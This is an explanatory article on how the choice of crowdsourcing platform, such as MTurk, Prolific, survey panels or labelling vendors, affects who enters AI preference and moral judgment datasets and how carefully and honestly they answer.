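# How the choice of crowdsourcing platform shapes preference and moral judgment datasets

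## Recruitment platforms and the value datasets built on them

Much of what AI developers and social scientists know about people's values comes from people paid to answer questions online. A recruitment platform is a service that finds and pays these people. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) opened in 2005 and was for years the best known. Prolific, CloudResearch Connect, survey panels and data-labelling companies do similar work under different rules. A platform's worker pool is the people it can recruit at a given time. Researchers usually use the pool as a stand-in for a target population they want to learn about, such as US adults or the users of a chatbot.

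How well a platform's workers represent the wider population depends on who joins, whom the platform accepts and what it rewards. This matters most when there are no correct answers to check against. If a bad pool of workers mislabels photographs of cats, someone can catch the errors, but when workers report their values, the answers from an unrepresentative pool just look like unusual values.

### What the datasets contain

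A preference dataset records choices or ratings among AI outputs. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. One candidate response offers comfort drawn from the user's faith, another gives a secular reminder that healing takes time, and a worker picks the one they prefer. The record contains the prompt, the candidates and the choice. In Community Alignment, the dataset this team at Meta released, workers chose among four candidates and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

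Other studies collect ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk with 21 language models, sometimes about their own values or controversial subjects. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

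Developers use such records to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected responses. With either approach, if the people choosing tend to favor certain kinds of responses, the model learns to favor them too. Researchers also use the data to study differences between people. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, uses PRISM in experiments on fitting models to individual users.

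A moral judgment dataset records judgments about whether acts, rules or situations are right, wrong, fair or harmful. For one such dataset, *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate online comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". In one comment, the writer asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian cultural sphere found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa did not. The same people then responded to 36 general moral statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", and the researchers turned these responses into scores on six moral dimensions, including care, loyalty and purity.

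Psychologists use data like these to compare cultures. AI developers use them to train content filters and to test whether a model's moral verdicts match people's. Both groups hope to find regional splits like the one above, so it matters how the raters in each region were recruited.

### From posting to payment

MTurk was an open marketplace whose workers largely selected themselves. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* in the summer of 2026, applicants gave a name, an email address and a country of residence, and Amazon reviewed each application within three business days. US residents also had to supply tax details, and a failed identity check was final. In its *Participation Agreement*, Amazon disclaimed responsibility for screening workers or requesters (the people who post tasks) and for settling disputes between them.

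The requester wrote the task, set the reward and time limit, and decided which qualifications a worker needed. A common one was the approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters had accepted. Amazon granted the "Masters" qualification using statistical models that weighed approval rates, time on the marketplace and variety of work, and workers could not apply for it. Amazon also offered "Premium Qualifications" to workers who had filled in optional profile questions. Workers saw a list of the tasks they qualified for and chose which to take. The requester and Amazon therefore determined who was eligible for a moral survey, and the respondents were the eligible workers who happened to be online, found it in the list and thought it worth the money.

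On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the requester decided whether to pay and had 30 days to approve or reject the work. The platform's agreement allowed rejection only for "good cause", but Amazon did not judge whether the requester had one. A rejection cancelled the payment and lowered the worker's approval rate, which reduced the number of tasks that worker would see next.

Amazon stopped taking new MTurk customers on July 30, 2026 and closed the service permanently on September 30. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), requesters had until October 30 to review the last submissions, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically. The company also withdrew MTurk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two of its tools for labelling data and reviewing model outputs. Kauffman (2026), who once did this work full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers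 Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one point. In The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, describes years of decline before the closure, during which many workers moved to rival platforms.

Universities disagree about how to handle studies in progress after the closure. Purdue University (2026) lets researchers with exempt (low-risk) studies switch from MTurk to Prolific without filing a modification if only the platform changes, but requires one if the participant population changes. In *Amazon MTurk Closure*, William & Mary asks researchers to file a modification for every study that listed MTurk, and accepts Prolific as a replacement. Purdue's rule is sensible for research ethics but would be hard to apply to measurement, because a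 new platform nearly always brings a new worker pool.

Prolific manages a pool of research participants. Members fill in a profile, the researcher picks filters and quotas, and the company shows the study to members whose profiles fit, who claim places until it is full. CloudResearch Connect works in much the same way. PRISM shows what researchers can and can't control on Prolific. Kirk and colleagues filtered for fluent English. For the UK and the US, they could order samples of at least 300 people each, matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific offered no such samples for other countries, so the team set up 33 separate national studies and capped the numbers to keep the most active countries from dominating the sample. Some participants had still been born in or lived in countries without a study of their own, in some cases perhaps because their Prolific profiles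 were out of date or wrong.

The researcher also sets the pay and reviews the submissions. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and the team told participants they would not be paid if they had a language model write their answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that all participants were active internet users who came from a single platform and chose to do this task for this pay.

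A market-research panel is a register of people who have agreed to take surveys. The company that runs it chooses whom to invite and rewards them under its own scheme; members do not see an open list of tasks. The client specifies the sample and receives the answers. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues commissioned such a survey from the polling company YouGov, with 3,000 adults in each of five countries. YouGov matched each national sample on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race.

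Recruitment quotas can go unfilled. Davani and colleagues recruited raters for D3CODE through an "online survey pool" and wanted at least 15% of raters in each region to be 50 or older, because older people are less active on such services. By their own counts, the share was about 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. They also removed anyone who failed at least one of five control questions, so the final 4,309 raters are the people who accepted an invitation and passed all five.

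Data-labelling companies do the most selection, because they hire people much as a temp agency does. The vendor behind Community Alignment invited candidates and set their hourly rates by country and education, from $28 to $90. Candidates could decline, and in India 69% of those who did the work were men. Workers then completed ten training tasks. About one task in eleven was an attention test, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and workers who failed two or more of these tests were removed. The vendor organised workers in groups of 500. A group could start the real work only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its sampled written explanations as medium or high quality. The project dropped more than 350 people for failing repeated checks. Workers over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video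 call. The company, the client and the auditors all influenced whose preferences were included in the dataset.

Volunteer websites have few of the screening and payment systems that recruitment platforms use. The Moral Machine, described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), showed visitors dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group of people or another, and asked which outcome they preferred. Anyone could take part without being screened, and participants were unpaid. The sample therefore depended on who came across news stories and social media posts about the site and was curious enough to visit.

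### Where the datasets came from

Other widely used datasets fit the same types. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes et al., 2020) collected everyday social rules and judgments about them from MTurk workers. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) also used MTurk for ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with moral labels. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which used about 40 contractors hired through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI.

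| Dataset | Year | Recruitment source | Countries | Recorded about the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues | 2018 (published) | Volunteers on an open website | 233 countries and territories | Location; optional age, gender, income, education, religion, politics |
| Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues | 2020 (published) | MTurk | Mostly long-term US residents | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, social class |
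| ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 (published) | MTurk | US, Canada, UK | No worker traits in the released data |
| InstructGPT rankings, Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 (published) | Upwork and Scale AI | Mostly US and Southeast Asia | Optional survey: age, gender, ethnicity, nationality, education |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2023 (collected) | Prolific | 38 of residence, 75 of birth | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, English level, AI use, values in own words |
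| D3CODE, Davani and colleagues | 2024 (published) | An "online survey pool" | 21 | Age, gender, country, self-rated social status, six moral scores |
| Survey for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 2026 (published) | YouGov | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Age, gender, education, region; race in the US |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | Apr–May and Sept–Oct 2025 (collected) | An unnamed data-labelling platform | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |

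Researchers can no longer use MTurk to extend the two datasets built on it, or to check whether a surprising result was specific to its pool of workers.

Datasets that don't name their platform create a different problem, because readers can't tell whether another dataset drew on the same pool of workers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for dataset builders to answer publicly, including which platform they used, why they chose it, how they selected people and what they paid. Community Alignment's documentation covers pay and quality checks in more detail than most, but it doesn't name the platform.

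The last column matters just as much, because when a dataset records each person's age, education and country along with their answers, an analyst can at least compare similar people across platforms. Anthropic's early data on helpful and harmless responses does not allow this. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in it, with nothing to link an answer to the person who gave it. Even where traits are recorded, the comparison is limited, because no dataset in the table records why a person joined the platform or how much they needed the money.

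### Platform, enrolment and response effects

Suppose a town wants to know what residents think of a new bus timetable. One interviewer questions people at the bus station at eight in the morning, and another telephones people at home in the evening. The station interviewer hears more complaints, partly because the people there take the bus, while the telephone also reaches people who drive. The setting can also change a person's answer. The same passenger might call the timetable a disgrace when she is late and cold at the station, but say it's not too bad when someone phones her after dinner.

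A platform effect is a difference in collected answers that the platform causes, with the target population held fixed. The gap between the two interviewers' results corresponds to a platform effect because both were asking about the same town. An enrolment effect arises because different people join a platform or get admitted to the study, and it corresponds to the part of the gap that comes from reaching passengers at one place and drivers at the other. A response effect arises because the same person would answer differently under another platform's pay, rules or habits, like the passenger who changes her answer.

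Online, each gate described above can affect who enrols. Community Alignment's vendor required some English even from workers who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the written explanations. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places where nobody speaks English, and they suspect that the rule made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. More careful answers from the workers who did enrol would not correct for these gaps.

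Response effects come from the incentives people face after they are recruited. Díaz and colleagues point to research in which workers given an unclear task tried to judge from the requester's standpoint instead of resolving the ambiguity themselves. This does little harm when the task is to label a photograph of a cat, but it defeats the purpose of a question about values, where the requester wants the worker's own view. The designers of Community Alignment told participants not to consider what the company might value, which suggests that they saw this danger. Participants also knew that they had to justify their choices in writing, and they could lose the job if their explanations were poor. Some may therefore have leaned towards the response that was easiest to defend. This is a guess, but it shows how a check meant to protect the quality of preference data could alter the preferences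 people report.

A raw difference between two datasets may have causes other than the platform. PRISM and Community Alignment used different platforms, but they also differ in language, year, countries and the responses people could choose from. The choice of responses alone can change the results. In the YouGov survey, each person picked from four responses. The researchers had selected three of them to represent different values, and the fourth was a language model's default. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Counting those picks shifted the overall results towards what the researchers call self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance, even though the people and the platform were the same.

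Agreement between two datasets can also mislead. If one platform attracts more religious people but its rules nudge everyone towards neutral, easily defended answers, the enrolment and response effects shift the averages in opposite directions, and the results may closely match another platform's. An analyst would then see no platform effect, even though the platforms differ in both who takes part and how they answer.

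## Who joins each platform and who is admitted to a study

A person's opinion enters a dataset only if they have internet access, join the platform, see the study, meet its requirements, accept it and finish it. People drop out at every stage, and small differences in who drops out multiply from one stage to the next. Suppose 40% of a population would answer yes to a moral question. These people are twice as likely as the others to join a platform and, once they have joined, one and a half times as likely to accept the study. They are therefore three times as likely to end up in the sample, and about 67% of the sample says yes. That is about 27 points too high, even though everyone answered honestly and carefully.

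### From a population to a sample

Platforms have little data on people who never joined, so the first two stages are hard to study. France's national statistical institute can reach these people because it draws its sample at random from a register of dwellings and collects answers online, by telephone or on paper. *Who are the online panelists* (Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues, 2025) used 14,892 of the institute's interviews to find out who joins online survey panels. About 11% of people aged 15 and over had never used the internet, so no platform could have reached them. Only 5.5% had ever belonged to a panel, and 1.8% belonged to one at the time.

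The panel members were younger than everyone else, with a mean age of 41 against 50, and only about a tenth were older than 63. More of them were women (62% against 53%), and more had jobs (67% against 51%). They also had more education. Their households were not clearly richer or poorer.

A researcher could correct for most of that with quotas. The bigger problem is that panel members also used social networks more, posted more messages and expressed political opinions online more often, and these differences remained after Legleye and colleagues accounted for age, sex, education, living standard, family situation and size of town. Members who had first joined for the extra income did not differ significantly from the rest in these habits.

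Legleye and colleagues conclude that online panels cannot represent the general population, though they accept that a particular survey on a particular panel may come close to the truth. In a survey of bicycle ownership, it probably doesn't matter much that the respondents like to post about politics. It matters more for a dataset of values, because people who enjoy expressing their opinions may well have different opinions from people who don't. The French panels mostly pay in vouchers for market research, so the exact figures may not apply to Prolific or Connect.

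*Social Media, Web, and Panel Surveys* (Lehdonvirta, Oksanen and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of self-selection into online surveys. In economic self-selection, people join a panel for the rewards. In topical self-selection, they come across a single survey on a website and answer it because the subject interests them. The Moral Machine's unpaid visitors are a clear case of topical self-selection, while MTurk's workers mostly joined for the money. Both kinds can occur on a platform where workers pick studies from a list, since a worker who joined for the money may still skip a study because it is about abortion.

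After joining a platform, a worker has to see a study while it still has places. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers on July 28, 2026, admitting any adult living in the US, the UK or Canada and setting no quotas. The sample included 601 of the 101,954 workers then active in the US, 1,779 of the 53,504 in the UK and 120 of the 12,785 in Canada. The UK had about a third of the active workers in the three countries but supplied 71% of the sample.

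The most likely explanation is the time of day. A study that opens in the British morning can fill up while most Americans are asleep, although Sehgal and colleagues don't say when theirs opened. Within each country, the sample matched the active pool fairly well on most demographic traits, but it had too few workers with under 100 approved submissions, even though the survey required no experience. Perhaps regulars check the site more often and get to new studies first.

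Many researchers also require experience on the platform. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), a study of how people use advice from machines, accepted only US nationals on Prolific who had completed at least 100 studies with an approval rate of 95% or more. In the two samples it describes, 7% of participants were Black and 7% to 8% were Hispanic, compared with 13% and 18% in the census. Asian Americans made up 10% to 14% of the samples, compared with 6% in the census. These figures don't show how much of these differences came from the experience filter and how much already existed in Prolific's pool.

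The same screening questions can exclude very different shares of people on different platforms. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) compared MTurk with Prime Panels, a service that combines many market-research panels. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sells Prime Panels. On MTurk, 446 of 474 people (94.1%) answered all four screening questions correctly, while on Prime Panels 534 of 782 did (68.3%). Prime Panels' members were more diverse in age, education and religiosity, but the service normally turns away anyone who fails the screening, so a researcher who chooses it for its diversity loses nearly a third of its potential participants.

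Admission often depends on how quickly people respond as well. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a German survey on Prolific, invited all 6,032 eligible people and closed once it had its 1,200 participants. Of those invited, 1,260 started the study. Many of the other 4,772 may have opened the invitation too late rather than refused it.

Researchers make the final exclusions after people have taken part. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (2025), a moral judgment study of who should get treatment when there isn't enough for everyone, recruited people in North America and Europe through Prolific until it was full. It excluded 284 of the 2,282 participants for failing any of three attention checks or finishing in under five minutes. The remaining 1,998 had a mean age of 35.6 and an average of 16.3 years of education, roughly a university degree, and 42.1% were women. The sample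 contains few older people or people who left school early, though both groups have a lot at stake in triage.

### Nine samples and one questionnaire

In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues (2026) compared pools directly by giving 13,053 people the same questions. People volunteer for an opt-in pool, whereas a probability sample starts from a random draw of the population.

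According to a summary of the article on Fabio Giglietto's website, the fieldwork ran from June 2022 to November 2023. Lucid, a marketplace that sells access to many panels, and Forthright, a survey panel, supplied one sample each. Prolific and CloudResearch Connect each supplied two, one with demographic quotas and one without (marked "NR"). The last three samples were labeled Open MTurk, CR Toolkit and CRSTAL. The questionnaire was identical across platforms, but each platform used its own standard quotas and payments. The study therefore compares the platforms together with those quotas and payments, as a researcher would normally buy them.

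The questionnaire covered demographics, political attitudes and survey-taking habits, and included seven attention checks and two experiments. Stagnaro and colleagues used the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of the US electorate, as their benchmark. For each sample, they added up the absolute differences between its figures and the benchmark's. The same calculation for the second sample in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, with the census as the benchmark, gives a total of 28 points: 3 for women, 8 for Asian Americans, 6 for Black Americans and 11 for Hispanic Americans.

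Lucid and Forthright came closest to the benchmark on both attitudes and demographics. All nine samples were further off for Republicans than for the public as a whole, and further off on gun control than on other issues. Some of the apparent error may be real change in public opinion during the two or three years after the 2020 benchmark. This would affect all nine samples, so it shouldn't change their ranking much.

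The order looks very different for response validity, Stagnaro and colleagues' term for how seriously people answered. They combined measures of attention, effort, honesty, speeding and dropping out into one index.

| Samples | Response validity | Match to the 2020 benchmark | Answering on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect, Connect NR, Prolific, Prolific NR, CRSTAL | High | Weaker | Under 10% |
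| CR Toolkit | Middle | Weaker | Under 10% |
| Forthright | Middle | Among the two closest | About 70% |
| Lucid | Low | Among the two closest | About 70% |
| Open MTurk | Low | Weaker | Under 10% |

The samples most representative of the country contained more careless answers than some less representative samples. Open MTurk did badly on nearly every measure. Two attention checks at the start of the survey raised average validity from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the worst samples, without noticeably harming representativeness. Stricter filtering did the most damage on Lucid.

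*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) ran the same study on four platforms and found that phone and computer users were about equally attentive, while the platforms differed a good deal. Out of three attention checks, participants on Prolific passed an average of 2.79. The average was 2.52 on Pollfish, where most people use phones, and only 2.28 on MTurk, where most used computers. These results are evidence against the summary's suggestion that phones explain much of the trade-off, though the suggestion is plausible, since people on phones may be on a bus or half-watching television.

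I think the more likely explanation is the kind of person each service attracts.

Stagnaro and colleagues found that professional respondents, who take many studies, gave more valid answers and were concentrated in the less representative samples. Few people treat surveys as a job, but those who do have good reasons to be careful and to sit at a computer. Task design can strengthen this selection. Comparing four long chatbot responses is awkward on a small screen, so a preference dataset built from such comparisons will probably lean towards people with computers.

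The two experiments tested whether unusual samples also react unusually. In the first, some people rated spending on "welfare" and others rated spending on the "poor". Americans are generally much more willing to help the poor than to fund welfare, and this difference appeared in all nine samples. In the more representative samples, its size depended on people's party, race and age, but in the others these group differences didn't appear. The second experiment described the same risky choice in terms of either lives saved or deaths. The wording affected choices in every sample, and to a similar degree in every group.

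Stagnaro and colleagues then weighted the samples, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Weighting recovered the average effect of each experiment, even on Open MTurk, but it didn't recover the differences between groups. This could happen if people on a platform react differently from members of the same party elsewhere. Suppose that nationally, the word "welfare" lowers support by 30 points among Democrats and by 40 among Republicans, while on some platform it lowers support by 35 points in both parties. If the parties are the same size, the average is 35 points in both cases. Counting the platform's Republicans twice changes how much they contribute to the average but not how they react. Chance may also play a part, because the samples averaged only about 1,450 people, and group differences take more people to detect than overall effects do.

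This is a problem for many value datasets because their builders often want to know how groups differ. A platform could give a decent estimate of what Americans prefer on average but a poor one of what older or Republican Americans prefer. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Keeter, 2024) gives a similar warning about young people and Hispanic adults.

### What a "representative sample" fixes

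Several platforms sell samples that they call representative. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (2023) used one bought from Prolific, in which the combinations of age, sex and race or ethnicity were proportional to the US census. Matching each trait separately doesn't ensure this. For example, a sample of fifty young women and fifty older men meets targets of half women and half people over 45, but includes no older women or young men. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out that survey designers can set quotas for single traits but have no standard target for how the traits should combine.

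Even a sample that matches the population on every combination of age, sex and race is representative only on those traits. It may have the right number of Black women in their fifties, but they may be much more likely than other Black women their age to have a degree, vote Democratic or use a chatbot every day. Quotas make the values in a moral or preference dataset representative only if people who join the platform have the same values as people of the same age, sex and race who don't, and the French results make that hard to assume.

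Online samples often include too few people with less education. In 2016, Pew Research Center examined ten online samples of US adults and found that, before weighting, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% on average, about half their share of the adult population. Religiosity, which matters at least as much for moral questions, varies more widely on Prime Panels than on MTurk. A sample's political makeup is also left to chance unless the researcher sets a quota for it.

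Familiarity with AI is a newer gap, and it is important for preference datasets because they record people's judgments of chatbot output. About 63% of the workers Sehgal and colleagues surveyed in July 2026 said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. People who use a chatbot that often have probably grown used to its style and may prefer it as a result. An age quota would only partly correct for this.

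Researchers disagree about how much demographic quotas improve a sample's accuracy on other measures. Stagnaro and colleagues found that samples with quotas were also closer to the public on attitudes. Pew's study found that a sample's match on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education was a poor guide to its accuracy on other questions. The nine-sample results are more consistent with Pew's than they first seem, because Lucid and Forthright came closer to the benchmark than even the versions of Prolific and Connect with quotas. Quotas can't explain all of that advantage, so some of it probably comes from who is in each platform's pool.

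Excluding participants after data collection can also unbalance a sample recruited to quotas. *Sex differences in blackout* (2026) set targets for age, sex, race and ethnicity on Prolific, and 548 people completed the survey. The study then excluded 30 of them for getting less than 80% of the attention checks right. Removing 30 people out of 548 won't change the sample much, but if most of them were young men, the final sample would have too few young men. A dataset's documentation should therefore give the demographics of the people who remain after exclusions.

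### Coverage outside the United States and Britain

Most of this evidence is about Americans, and platforms have fewer participants in other countries. *Dis-Empowerment Online* (2020) recruited 907 people on Prolific from the US, the UK and Germany. It obtained representative samples for the US and the UK but could not match the German population on gender and age. Kirk and colleagues faced the same limit when they built PRISM.

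The size of the pool explains part of this. *Hybrid Panels* found 6,032 eligible people in Germany, while Prolific had 53,504 active workers in the UK in July 2026, even though Germany has more inhabitants. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the German study also required fluent German and a 95% approval rate. Still, the survey used about a fifth of the eligible people. Two German moral surveys of that size would probably share many participants, so the second would be a weak check on the first. The researchers also expected their respondents to be younger, more left-leaning and better educated than the German population.

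Market-research services reach more countries. *Polling Across Borders* ran the same survey through Lucid and Morning Consult, a polling company, in Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, the Philippines and the US. Both services' samples had too many college-educated people, and the share of people who take surveys very often varied greatly between countries. The two services still gave broadly similar results on political judgments and on an experiment about corruption, including the experiment's effects on different groups.

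That agreement is encouraging, but two samples with too many graduates can agree because they share the same bias. The results from Brazil are stronger evidence because they were close to those of earlier research that used a probability sample. A similar check in Nigeria or India would be more informative, since college graduates make up a smaller share of the population there than in the US.

Uneven coverage is especially a problem when comparing countries. If the American sample has census quotas and the German one consists of whoever answered first, a difference in moral views may be due to differences in age or education.

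### How a pool changes over time

The people who work on a platform can change over time. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022), drawing on earlier work by Arechar and Rand, report that many new workers joined MTurk in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Samples became more demographically diverse and less attentive. A comparison of moral surveys from February and April of that year would therefore mix the effects of the pandemic with those of the new arrivals.

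The total number of workers can hide this kind of turnover. *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (2020) reported 48,454 UK residents registered on Prolific. The number of active UK workers in July 2026 was only about 10% higher, although "registered" and "active" may not mean the same thing. Neither number shows how many of the 2020 workers were still there. Those who stayed had also gained access to ChatGPT, which didn't exist in 2020, and that change matters for preference data.

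The nine-sample ranking is also dated, since its fieldwork ended in November 2023. Open MTurk, one of the two samples with the lowest validity, no longer exists. If many former MTurk workers join Prolific or Connect, those platforms' high validity scores from 2022 and 2023 will apply to only some of their workers.

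## Inattention, dishonesty and what they do to value data

A sample can match the population on every trait and still mislead, because some participants don't read the questions and others lie about who they are. Careless responding means answering without regard to the content of the question. Dishonest workers may read very closely, because they need to work out which lie will get them into the study. Many people do both, but researchers need different tests to detect each behavior, and each distorts value data differently.

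### How careless workers answer

People are bad at answering at random, so careless workers often fall into simpler habits. In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) describes straightlining, which means giving the same answer to one question after another, and bandlining, which means cycling through a few options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Bandlining looks less suspicious. A worker who straightlines at "agree" through twenty moral statements is recorded as endorsing all twenty, including any that contradict each other.

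The usual defense is an attention check, a question with a known right answer. The simplest version is an instruction placed among ordinary items, such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". Hauser, Moss and colleagues used impossible claims like "I work 28 hours in a typical workday" in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (2022). A worker clicking at random among Community Alignment's four responses would pass an attention test one time in four, so passing a single test is weak evidence of attention.

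Researchers also look for impossibly fast responses, long runs of identical answers and nonsense in text boxes, or they ask the same question twice. For *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) asked people whether the government should invest in green energy, then asked again 21 questions later. The correlation between the two answers was 0.87 on Prolific and on CloudResearch's filtered version of MTurk, but 0.54 on MTurk itself. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Few people change their minds about green energy that quickly, so the lower figure suggests more careless answering on MTurk.

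Easy attention checks miss many careless workers. In one MTurk sample, 94% selected "strongly agree" when told to and 98% could multiply three by four, but only 52% could identify which of three short videos they had watched earlier in the survey. A worker who clicks "strongly agree" on every item will pass any check that asks for that answer.

Some people who are paying attention also fail attention checks. Douglas and colleagues cite earlier research in which some participants thought seriously about the statement "All my friends are aliens", reasoning that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) cites laboratory studies in which 14% to 18% of motivated or supervised participants failed such checks, as did up to 28% of unmotivated ones. Cuskley and Sulik therefore exclude participants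 only if they fail more than one check.

### False eligibility and false identity

Workers who don't qualify for a study don't get paid for it, which gives them a reason to lie. In April 2022, OConnell, Bautista and colleagues ran the same survey on MTurk and Prolific for *Caution when Crowdsourcing*. They wanted only people aged 18 to 25, and paid Amazon an extra $0.50 per person to recruit that age group. In the survey, 125 of the 354 MTurk workers gave an age outside the range, while none of the 345 people on Prolific did. This method catches only workers who give inconsistent ages, so it misses anyone who gave the same false age both times.

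Some people retake a survey with different answers until they qualify. *Assessing Diabetes-Relevant Data Provided by Undergraduate and Crowdsourced Web-Based Survey Participants* describes an MTurk health survey that drew 4,165 responses in six months. Of these, 1,246 came from 533 internet addresses, each used two to six times. People at 277 of those addresses reported having diabetes on at least one attempt. Sharing within a family or office seems unlikely to account for most of the repeated addresses.

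Researchers can also check for false answers by asking about things that don't exist. In 2021, Hays, Qureshi and colleagues asked MTurk workers whether they had either of two made-up illnesses (*Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, 2023). This catches both liars and people who tick "yes" to everything, but researchers can't tell from the answer which is which.

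In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) tested honesty more directly. They offered a small bonus for each number puzzle that people said they had solved, and made the last puzzle unsolvable. In September 2020, about 84% of Prolific participants didn't claim to have solved it, compared with 55% on MTurk. Across the platforms, 79% of people who had passed the attention checks were honest, compared with 62% of those who hadn't.

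In a second round in March 2021, the team advertised a well-paid future study and set its age range so that nobody could qualify. A programming error hid the age range from the women, so only the men's answers are usable. About 43% of the men on MTurk claimed to be eligible anyway, compared with 11% on CloudResearch and 7% on Prolific.

The most damaging lie for value data is probably about where someone lives. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) reports studies from 2018 to 2023 by Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues. They showed pictures of objects to MTurk workers with a record of providing bad data. When American and Indian English had different names for the object, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal", 96% of these workers gave the Indian name. The team also interviewed some of them by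 video and found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker accounts.

A worker in India who has bought an American account may answer a moral survey sincerely and carefully, but the answers don't belong in a dataset about Americans, and no attention check will reveal the problem. This is an enrolment effect, whereas carelessness caused by a platform's pay or rules is a response effect. Workers who pass off an AI tool's answers as their own are dishonest in a different way, and they also tend to pass attention checks.

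### Twenty-seven contradictions

Kay's study uses a simple test to show how bad the data can get. Kay wrote or adapted 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so answers to the two should correlate negatively across a sample. A positive correlation means that many people gave similar answers to opposite statements.

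Kay gave the same questionnaire to four samples of Americans and paid everyone $1.15, about $8 an hour, with money from Union College. Connect supplied 100 people on April 15, 2024, and Prolific supplied 100 on July 28. Kay also recruited an unfiltered sample of 400 MTurk workers between April 15 and 17, and another 600 in November who had all completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%.

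On Connect and Prolific, all 27 correlations were negative. With only 100 people in each sample, 21 correlations on Connect and 23 on Prolific passed Kay's strict test for ruling out chance. The weaker ones were mostly between statements that aren't quite opposites, since a person can, for example, like to play it safe and still find danger exciting.

On MTurk, 26 of the 27 pairs (96%) had a significantly positive correlation, in the unfiltered sample and among the high-reputation workers. The exception was the pair about being a Democrat or a Republican. Kay suspects that the capital letters drew workers' attention, or that workers thought their answer might qualify them for future studies.

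| Pair of statements | Connect | Prolific | MTurk, unfiltered | The same, after screening | MTurk, high reputation | The same, after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never get sick / almost always have a cold | −0.25 | −0.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Talk a lot / rarely talk | −0.56 | −0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Like order / crave chaos | −0.24 | −0.44 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
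| Extrovert / introvert | −0.85 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Democrat / Republican | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.23 |

Kay then screened the MTurk data as an ordinary researcher might, excluding anyone who took less than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half of the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This removed 47% of the unfiltered sample, and 18 of the 27 pairs were still significantly positive. Among the high-reputation workers, it removed 61%, and seven pairs were still significantly positive.

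The figure of seven out of 27 makes screening look more effective than it was, because with fewer people left, a correlation has to be larger to count as significant. Screening mostly weakened the nonsensical correlations without eliminating them. In the screened high-reputation sample, 24 of the 27 correlations were still above zero, and only the political pair was significantly negative, as it should be.

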